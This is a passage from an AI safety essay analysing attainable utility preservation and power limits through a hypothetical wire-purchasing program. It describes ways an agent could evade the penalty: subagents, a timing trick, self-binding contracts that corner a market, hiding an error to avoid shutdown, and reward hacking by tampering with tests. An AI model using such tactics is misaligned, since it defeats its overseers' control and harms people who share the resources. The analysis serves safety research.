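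An earlier post by Armstrong, *Appendix*, shows how much power a subagent could gain. In its example, certain squares along a corridor permanently give a robot the ability to teleport, and the red button is reachable only by teleporting. With a heavy enough penalty, a lone robot zigzags down the corridor to stay exactly two moves from the nearest of these squares. If it can build a subagent, the subagent steps onto one of the squares and teleports to the blue button. The subagent also commits to taking the robot to the red button within two turns if asked, which keeps the robot's attainable utility the same, but the robot never asks. In a comment on the post, Turner described this kind of problem as the main open challenge in measuring impact.

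Designers could try to count the subagent's power as well. Armstrong defines the power of the pair as what the two could achieve by working together, but calculating it requires designers to specify what counts as a subagent. He compares a robot that goes straight past the red button because of its program with a boulder that rolls past it because of its momentum. Neither can turn towards the button, so it is hard to say why only the robot's power should count. A commenter on the post points out that the formula doesn't distinguish subagents from people, so a version that counted everyone's power could give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal.

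Research on shutdown partly addresses this problem. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) quotes a requirement from 2015 that an agent should have an incentive to build subagents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and claims to construct agents that meet it. Nayebi adopts the same requirement. The requirement lets people stop a subagent, but it doesn't limit what the subagent can do before then. At 200,000 orders a day, the second purchasing program would place more than 8,000 orders in the hour it might take someone to notice.

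### Timing and self-imposed limits

Turner hoped to remove the agent's reason for building such a subagent by using the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. The subagent could then keep the penalty at zero only by stopping the agent from getting better at its task, so the agent would gain nothing by building it.

Armstrong replied with a subagent that exploits timing. Suppose the purchasing program needs ten steps to build a second program, and starts by giving it a rule about when to begin work. If the second program is ready after step 10, it makes both programs wait one step and then starts work. If it is ready after step 11, it starts work immediately. Work begins on step 12 in both cases, so at any point during construction, the first program's prospects are the same whether it continues building or pauses for a step. Turner's last formula compares these two options, so the penalty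 is zero. The first program never pauses while building, so the trick delays it by only one step.

The trick works only if building the second program is slightly worse than the best plan. If it were the best plan, pausing would be equally good, and under Turner's rule an agent that loses nothing by waiting should wait. This exception follows from the formula, but it probably offers little protection, since a slightly better plan will usually exist.

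Turner acknowledged that the problem had survived all his revisions, and took this as weak evidence that it was harder than earlier ones. He remained optimistic because other problems that critics had called fatal to AUP had turned out to be fixable design choices. However, Armstrong's more general version of the problem makes that record less reassuring.

More generally, Armstrong argues that an agent can evade the penalty without a subagent by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future. In the grid, a robot that disables its own steering can walk straight past the red button without a penalty, because it can't turn towards the button. Similarly, the purchasing program could first sign a binding agreement never to obtain more than 20,000 units a day, and then pay every supplier not to sell to anyone else. Its attainable utility for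 obtaining wire would stay at 20,000, but the workshops could no longer buy any. Turner basically agreed that this was a problem, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no incentive to restrict itself.

### Power that the penalty doesn't register

An agent can also gain power in ways that don't help with the auxiliary goals. When Turner considered staying switched on as the only auxiliary goal, he imagined an agent that builds a machine to monitor its behaviour. If the agent ever focuses on survival, the machine keeps its chance of surviving at the original level. The agent can then gain any amount of power for other purposes without a penalty. He later said a similar device could defeat random auxiliary goals. Using the task itself as the auxiliary goal avoids this, because an agent can't get better at its task while its ability to do that task stays the same.

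However, this choice makes the penalty worse at detecting side effects. Turner thought that a system much more intelligent than people would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over it, because it would know that breaking them would get it into trouble. He therefore saw the system gaining power over people as the more important problem.

Victoria Krakovna, one of the researchers behind relative reachability, wasn't convinced that the worst disasters require an agent to gain power. She gave the example of an AI that earns reward for designing new viruses in a laboratory. If the AI accidentally lets a virus escape and causes a pandemic, it doesn't get better at designing viruses, so the formula doesn't penalise it. But the formula does penalise the AI for reading biology textbooks, because that makes it better at its task.

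Krakovna proposed testing an agent that can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. If the penalty works, the agent should choose the first option at some value of λ, instead of only switching between the other two as λ changes. The off-switch gridworld has no equivalent of the first option.

Another safety researcher, Rohin Shah, objected to the definition of impact in Turner's essays, where an event affects an agent's power by changing how much the agent expects to achieve. An agent that predicts everything perfectly never changes its expectations. If the purchasing program knows on Monday that it will sign exclusive contracts on Tuesday, its expectations on Monday already include everything it will gain from them, so it registers no change in its power when it signs.

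Random auxiliary goals avoid this difficulty because the agent isn't following the best plan for them, so its prospects of achieving them change even if it predicts everything. Shah thought these goals measured power quite well, except in very strange circumstances or when an agent was trying to fool the measure. Without them, he argued, Turner's formula amounts to telling the agent to pursue its task, but not in the long term. For a similar effect, he preferred the simpler methods of satisficing, in which an agent settles for a good enough result, and quantilisation, in which it chooses at random from the better actions.

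Turner answered that people judge power by the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. By that standard, an agent that acquires a lot of money gains power even if it knew the money was coming. Shah replied that if the definition can rely on human intuition, designers could just as well ask for an agent that people consider nice. Turner's formula partly avoids Shah's objection, because it compares the program's prospects after signing the contracts with its prospects after doing nothing, and a perfect predictor can still calculate that difference. But the penalty then depends heavily on what would happen if the program did nothing, which the timing trick manipulates.

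### Resisting shutdown

A reader of Turner's essays worried that a penalty on decreases might give the program a reason to resist being switched off, because shutdown reduces its attainable utility to 0. Turner replied that this problem matters much less if designers penalise only increases, measured against doing nothing. If the company will switch the program off at midnight whatever the program does, its attainable utility at midnight is 0 even if it does nothing, so the shutdown causes no penalty.

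The concern remains when the program's own action would lead to shutdown. Suppose the program discovers that it has been ordering the wrong grade of wire. The buyer will switch it off if it tells her, but she won't notice the mistake if it does nothing. Telling her would reduce its total attainable utility from 0.8 to 0. The penalty is λ times this drop divided by the scaling term, which is also 0.8, so it equals λ. The penalty would therefore give the program a reason to keep quiet, even if it never tried to disable its off-switch.

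Penalising only increases would remove this reason, although staying on could still earn the program more task reward. This penalty would also miss some serious harms. The same reader imagined a health assistant that earns the most reward when its patient can't get ill, which it could achieve by killing the patient. Doing so wouldn't increase the assistant's power, and would probably lead people to switch it off. Turner agreed that an agent might still cause harm of this kind, but his conjecture was about existential catastrophes.

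### What training teaches an agent

The arguments so far treat the penalised reward as the agent's goal. Turner no longer thinks training usually gives an agent this goal, and he has added a warning to his essays on AUP that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception. In a 2022 essay about training methods such as PPO, which he and his colleagues had used in SafeLife, he argued that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. A robot that gets a reward for throwing away rubbish becomes better at recognising rubbish and more inclined to pick it up, but it doesn't necessarily come to want reward.

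If he is right, subtracting an AUP penalty from reward may not teach an agent to avoid power. A purchasing program penalised for signing exclusive contracts might learn to avoid exclusive contracts, long documents or certain suppliers. If it later had the chance to write a second program, a situation that never came up in training, none of these habits would stop it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* tests for this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal doesn't.

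Turner's later view also weakens the objections to AUP. A program that has only learned to avoid long documents isn't trying to minimise a penalty, so it has no reason to create a subagent that exploits the definition of doing nothing.

Others think that trained systems pursue reward more often than Turner suggests. A forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the goal for a broad range of learning algorithms. Critics also point out that a training method that doesn't plan ahead can produce a network that does, and that the network might plan to get reward.

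Turner returned to the question in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. Language models often find unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to a test directly into their code. Turner distinguishes this from trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, and he sees little evidence that models do the latter. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead Claude gradually towards changing its own reward function, which it did in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. He still considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already learned what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

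A reply to the essay argues that models do try to complete "the task", but that their understanding of it is closer to reward than to what people intended. For example, it can include tampering with the code that tests their work. Such a model might treat a power penalty as another test to get around, in which case subagents would matter again.

Designers can calculate the penalty whenever the agent chooses an action, so they don't have to rely on what it learned in training. Overman and Bayati's version of the penalty works this way, scoring possible actions during use without changing the agent's training. But if designers calculate the original AUP penalty this way, an agent that plans around it can still use subagents and timing. A penalty in training may also be useful, but how well it works has to be tested. The SafeLife agents learned to cause fewer side effects on levels they had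 practised, which doesn't establish that a trained agent would avoid unfamiliar ways of gaining power.

### Which failures would a mentor prevent?

Researchers don't appear to have analysed how these failures would affect an agent that also defers to a mentor. The analysis below is new and not peer-reviewed. It is based on the definitions and theorems of Cohen and Hutter and of Cohen and colleagues.

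If neither the buyer nor the purchasing program has ever started another program that can place orders, starting one would be an unprecedented event. By the precedent theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic purchasing program probably won't be the first to do it. This holds even if the program keeps its own attainable utility constant, because the theorem doesn't depend on attainable utility.

The event doesn't have to mention subagents either. It could be "the program takes an action that will probably leave one owner with most of the region's wire within a month". This covers the second program and the contracts with suppliers, and designers wouldn't have to decide what counts as a subagent. But the event's description may be long because it includes a forecast. If the description takes 140 bits instead of the 40 in the earlier example, and the agent halves a model's weight for each extra bit,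 1 − β has to be about 10^30 times smaller.

The theorem covers only actions that the program chooses itself, so it has to rule out building the subagent. Once the subagent is running, its orders are part of the environment, like a supplier's price changes, and it could corner the market while the original program did nothing.

The protection is weaker if the buyer has already delegated some of her work to software. Suppose she once wrote a script that reorders paper every Friday. Then starting a program that places orders is no longer unprecedented. "Starting a program that can place more than 20 orders a day" is still unprecedented, but it takes a longer description, so the agent must be more pessimistic to avoid it reliably.

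An overworked mentor is also more likely to delegate. In an earlier example, the program referred 19,000 orders a day to a buyer who could review only 20. She might write a script to answer for her, which would set a precedent for delegation and make the script the mentor in practice. The company would then depend on the script's decisions, but the buyer's ten-year record is little evidence of how good those decisions would be.

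Cohen and colleagues' imitator won't write a script on its own if the buyer never would, as long as her real policy is among the models to which it gives significant weight. But suppose she writes one script for every 5,000 orders, or one a year at her pace. A program that copied her perfectly but handled 20,000 orders a day would write about four scripts a day, or 1,000 in a year of 250 working days.

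The precedent theorem could also help with failures that don't involve subagents, such as releasing a dangerous virus or disabling the off-switch. It applies if nobody has done so before, whether or not the agent would gain power. It offers less protection when the harmful action resembles something people ordinarily do. The buyer has probably kept quiet about a small mistake, and she may regularly sign contracts that restrict what her company can do. The program would then have precedents for hiding an error and for limiting its own future actions, unless the theorem covered a much more specific event.

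Deferring to a mentor doesn't solve the training problem. Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies to an agent that explicitly calculates the worst case before it acts, not to a network that has merely learned from reward to behave like that agent. Such a network might defer to the buyer only in situations that resemble its training, which might never have included a chance to build a second program.

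## What would the added bound cost?

A power limit would reduce what an agent achieves even if no agent could evade it. Suppose the company grows until it needs 10,000 units a day, and designers cap the program's orders at K times the buyer's 20. Without the cap, the program could order all 10,000 units in 12 hours, at about four seconds per order.

| K | Orders allowed per day | Share of the task | Working time per day |
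|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.2% | 1.4 minutes |
| 10 | 200 | 2% | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20% | 2.4 hours |
| 500 | 10,000 | 100% | 12 hours |

The company could do the task by running 50 programs with K = 10, but together they would be as powerful as one program with K = 500. The cap therefore has to apply to the combined power of everything the company runs.

A program with K = 1 could still be worth having, because the cap limits only how much it buys. If it found suppliers 5% cheaper than hers, it would save $1,000 a day on 20 orders.

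Experiments with penalties have found smaller losses than the table suggests. Overman and Bayati report that their method substantially reduced ethical violations in text-based games while preserving most of the reward. *RLVP* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model for the outcome and separately penalises it for breaking rules along the way. On one hard benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold. The model succeeded 9.7% of the time with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. But the model rarely succeeded even without the penalty, so its success rate couldn't fall far. Success stayed high in the paper's easier tasks, but there the model could obey the rules and still reach the same outcome, whereas a purchasing program has to buy less to obey a cap on orders.

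### What could justify a K above 1?

The buyer's record supports only a small K. If harmful orders occur independently and at a constant rate, her 50,000 orders without harm show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 50,000. At 20 orders a day, that means less than one harmful order in 800 working days. At 10,000 orders a day, the same rate would allow one every two days. Her record provides no evidence about harms that depend on the total ordered, such as cornering a market.

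The company could look at the market instead. If the region's suppliers sell 200,000 units of wire a day, buying 10,000 takes 5% of the supply and probably won't leave the workshops short. This is a good argument for K = 500, but it doesn't depend on how many orders the buyer can place. It would justify 10,000 orders just as well if she could place 200 a day, so the company might as well set the limit as a share of the market.

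The company could also raise K in stages. Nine doublings take the program from 20 orders a day to 10,240. If harm takes up to 20 working days to become visible, the company would have to wait that long at each stage, or 180 working days in total. The program would never buy more than twice what it had already bought without visible harm, although a single doubling can still be enough to cause a shortage in a market.

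*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes a more principled rule, in which an agent pursues its goal only as hard as the goal's reliability justifies. One version uses a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best fraction of some trusted set of choices. If the program picked from the best tenth of the daily plans the buyer might make, any harmful plan would be at most ten times as likely as if she had chosen. Setting K to 10 gives no such assurance, because ten times as many orders can be far more than ten times as risky. But every plan she could carry out contains at most 20 orders, so a quantiliser based on her plans would still complete only 0.2% of the task.

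### Finding a safe penalty weight

A penalty is more flexible than a cap because the agent can still make a large purchase if the purchase is valuable enough. But the designers have to choose λ, for example by Turner's procedure of starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

Whether this is safe depends on the order in which plans become worthwhile. Let u be a plan's task value and I its impact. As λ falls, a more valuable, higher-impact plan b overtakes plan a when

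$$\lambda<\frac{u_b-u_a}{I_b-I_a}$$

Suppose doing nothing has a value and an impact of 0, ordinary ordering has a value of 0.6 and an impact of 1, and cornering the market has a value of 1 and an impact of 10. Ordering beats doing nothing once λ is below 0.6. Cornering the market beats ordering only when λ is below 0.4/9, or about 0.044. If designers start λ at 10 and keep halving it, the program will start ordering at 0.3125, and they can stop there, well above the level at which it would corner the market.

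If cornering the market had an impact of only 2, it would be a better plan than ordering once λ fell below 0.4, so ordering would be the best plan only when λ was between 0.4 and 0.6. Halving λ from 0.625 to 0.3125 would skip that range, and the program would go from doing nothing to cornering the market in one adjustment.

This is why Turner's criterion is that every catastrophic plan should have at least ten times the impact of the most drastic acceptable one. He proves that, if the values of the reasonable plans also differ by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, designers can lower λ to a third of the level at which a reasonable plan appears without any catastrophic plan becoming the best. The scale needs an upper limit because otherwise the value of a catastrophic plan could be large enough to outweigh any penalty. The starting λ must also be high enough, and Turner suggests setting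 it by the impact of something trivial, like making one paperclip.

Designers would still have to judge informally whether the factor of ten holds, since they can't list every catastrophic plan. It may not hold for the purchasing program. If designers measure impact in units bought per day, the acceptable plan has an impact of 10,000 and the largest possible purchase has an impact of 20,000, only twice as much. If the company needed 200 units a day, the factor would be 100. The procedure therefore has the least margin when the task needs most of the agent's power, which is also when a cap would reduce the agent's usefulness the most.

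### An agent that does nothing or everything

Critics of Turner's revised formula objected that it might have no useful setting between an idle agent and an unrestrained one. The purchasing program can have this problem even under the original formula. Suppose the reward is 1 for filling the whole task, or 0.0001 per unit, and the auxiliary goal is to obtain as many units as possible by midnight. With the buyer's power as the scaling term, each order adds a penalty of λ/20. If λ is 0.0021, the penalty for each order exceeds the reward, so the program orders nothing. If λ is 0.0019, the reward exceeds the penalty, so it orders all 10,000 units, and no value of λ makes it stop at 2,000.

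This happens because reward and penalty both grow in proportion to the number of orders. Designers could instead penalise the square of the day's total. With n orders and a penalty of λ(n/20)², the best number is 0.02/λ, so λ = 0.00001 gives 2,000. The square has to apply to the day's total, because squaring each order's impact separately would cut the penalty for 2,000 orders from 10,000λ to only 5λ. The objection is therefore correct about some penalties but not all. AUP agents finished their tasks in several gridworlds without the side effects.

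Rohin Shah raises a more general doubt in a passage quoted in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started. He argues that it is hard for an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the agent useful all at once. He expects the first two aims to conflict strongly with the third, and thinks research has mostly neglected usefulness.

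Another contributor to the discussion explains how such a conflict could arise. In the real world, almost any action moves air molecules and changes who meets whom. If a penalty counts these effects, it can't distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones, and a λ high enough to stop the harmful ones also stops the harmless ones. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, but they would be relying on human values after all. The contributor expects choosing such goals to be easier than teaching an agent human values in full, and recommends testing impact measures in richer environments to find out how serious the problem is.

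Another contributor points out that AUP is meant to prevent catastrophes, not every side effect. An AI with AUP as its only safeguard might still do ordinary damage, so people could justify using it only for something as important as reducing the risk of human extinction, not for a task like buying wire.

### Rewards that come after many steps

A reader asked Turner how an agent under his revised formula could be superhuman. The formula lets the agent collect immediate reward but penalises it for improving its prospects of later reward. An agent rewarded for making paperclips can't make one in a single step. It can only start moving its arm towards the wire, which earns no immediate reward.

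Turner replied that the agent adds up reward over time, so it can take unrewarded steps if they lead to a large enough reward. He meant the agent to carry out plans with the resources it already has, like a walker who may explore freely between two altitudes. But he wasn't satisfied with the formula, and he agreed that it penalises the agent for approaching its goal.

The effect can be large for long tasks, because each step of the best plan has a penalty of about λ. If the purchasing program needs 200 messages to negotiate a better delivery schedule worth 1, the negotiation is worthwhile only when λ is below 0.005. With λ that low, a ten-step plan to buy up the market, also worth 1, has a total penalty of less than 0.05.

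Designers could reward the intermediate steps, such as each useful message. The reader doubted this would help, because people can reward only steps they recognise as useful. The agent would then do roughly what a person would have done, and designers could get that from an imitator.

Turner later preferred penalising gains averaged over many goals to penalising gains in the agent's own task. Under that version, a message to a supplier gets almost no penalty if it leaves the program's ability to hold wire, cash or paper unchanged, however much it helps the negotiation. The program could therefore outperform the buyer on long tasks that need skill, but it would still have trouble with tasks that require a large increase in its resources.

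### Pessimism and a penalty together

The pessimistic agent is already cautious without a power limit. Cohen and Hutter mention a 2003 study by Gaskett, who found that planning for the worst outcome did more harm than good. Their agent comes closer to that extreme as β approaches 1. Shah wrote in a newsletter summary that if β were high enough for the agent to be trusted, the agent might always defer to its mentor and so be useless. Cohen has also written that it isn't clear how useful the agent would be with β that high.

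This doesn't contradict Corollary 7, under which the probability of deferring tends to 0, because an agent that defers for its first thousand years can still satisfy the corollary.

Combining pessimism with a penalty can block improvements that either safeguard alone would permit. Suppose keeping the usual supplier has a value of 0.6 in every world-model and no penalty. A new supplier has a true value of 0.9 and a worst-case value of 0.7, and switching has a penalty of 0.15 with λ = 1. A pessimistic program without the penalty switches, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. A program with the penalty but no pessimism also switches, because 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, which is still more than 0.6. A program with both safeguards values the switch at 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, so it stays with the usual supplier and the company misses an improvement of 0.3.

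Choosing the two settings is also difficult because the right amount of caution depends on facts that designers may not have. Armstrong argues that with pessimistic agents and quantilisers, the extremes are easy to predict, but a setting that works well in one possible world may be disastrous in another. In his example, an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, and whether it should leave the button alone depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

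The power limit could sometimes make up for its own restrictions by allowing less pessimism. In the earlier example, avoiding a day with more than $1 million in orders required 1 − β to be about 9 × 10^−16. If the program can't place an order above that limit without the buyer, β no longer has to be high enough to avoid such a day. Suppose the worst remaining risk is the sanctioned supplier, whose rival world-model had a starting weight of 0.001. Then 1 − β can be 0.00001, about ten billion times larger, with the same 1% chance of failure. The program could then act in many situations where it would otherwise have to ask.

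But this works only if the limit holds at any β. A check that refers orders above the limit to the buyer would work, but treating the limit as an unprecedented event wouldn't, because that protection depends on β. A lower β also weakens the protection against every other event with a long description, including those that need no power, such as the contaminated batch of baby food. The exchange makes sense only if designers think the limit would keep the remaining disasters small.

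### The cost of measuring power

Overman and Bayati list the need to compute optimal Q-values as one of AUP's main limitations. Suppose the purchasing program considers 100 possible actions before each order and has 30 auxiliary goals. It needs 3,000 Q-values for the actions and 30 more for doing nothing. At 20,000 orders a day, it has about 1.4 milliseconds to compute each Q-value, which requires solving a planning problem that may extend months ahead. Measuring the buyer's power only once would add just 30 estimates, though each needs a realistic model of how she would choose.

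The program would have to approximate attainable utilities, and errors in its estimates would lead AUP to penalize even harmless actions. AUP adds up absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Suppose each estimate is independently 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low, with equal probability. An action that changes nothing would appear to change each attainable utility by 0.01 on average, or 0.3 over 30 goals. If the true attainable utilities average 0.5, the scaling term is about 15, so the action has an average penalty of about 0.02λ, while doing nothing has none.

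An order worth 0.0001 would have to overcome that false penalty, so orders would rarely be worthwhile unless λ were about 0.005 or less. More accurate estimates would allow a higher λ but take longer to compute. Overman and Bayati instead use overseers' scores, which avoid this computation but don't measure power.

### When great power would prevent harm

A limit on power also applies when using that power would help people. Suppose a storm brings down the electrical lines to a hospital, and the repair crews need 15,000 units of cable. The program could order them in 18 hours without a cap, but would take seven and a half days with K = 100 and 75 days with K = 10.

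An impact penalty measured against doing nothing has the same effect. It penalises the program for buying up the region's cable, but not for leaving the hospital without electricity. Pessimism could make this worse. A purchase of that size has never happened before, so the program would probably defer to the buyer, who needs 750 days to place 15,000 orders by hand. One reader of Cohen's summary of the work observed that this kind of conservative agent won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

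The company could let two managers lift the cap in an emergency. This would cut the delay to the time it takes to reach them, but the limit would be no more reliable than their judgement. They would often depend on the program's own report of the shortage, and rewarding the program for full shelves gives it an incentive to exaggerate.

### Ordinary limits on permissions, spending and speed

The company could get much of this protection without measuring attainable utility. It could give the program an account that accepts at most 200 orders a day, a budget of $200,000 and no authority to sign contracts. These limits reduce performance as much as a cap with K = 10, but they take little computation and work whatever the program learned in training. They also restrict the power the program has on its first day, which AUP exempts. If the bank enforces the budget, it also limits a second program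 that spends the company's money.

Developers already build such controls for language-model agents. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions Progent, which grants each use of a tool only the privileges it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse. The paper also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, which has labels for marking a tool as read-only or destructive. These labels are only advisory, so a separate guard has to enforce them. The paper's experiments give a reason not to leave enforcement to the agent, because none of the models trained for them learned to ask which contact the user meant when a request could refer to more than one.

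Permissions don't stop an agent from misusing the access it needs for its task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. They occurred in 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal, so checking only the result would have missed them. The rate was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but it was still 8.4% on unambiguous tasks that contained a trap.

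A power penalty wouldn't necessarily close this gap. If the purchasing program changes a colleague's delivery address by mistake, the change is unauthorised, but AUP would barely penalise it because the program can easily reverse it and gains almost nothing. A rule against editing other people's records would work better.

A penalty is more useful for routes to power that nobody thought to forbid, such as the options on next year's wire. The program could also persuade the buyer to raise its limit from 200 orders a day to 2,000. A permission system would allow the new limit because she approved it, but AUP would count the increase as a gain in power if the formula extended far enough into the future to include her decision.
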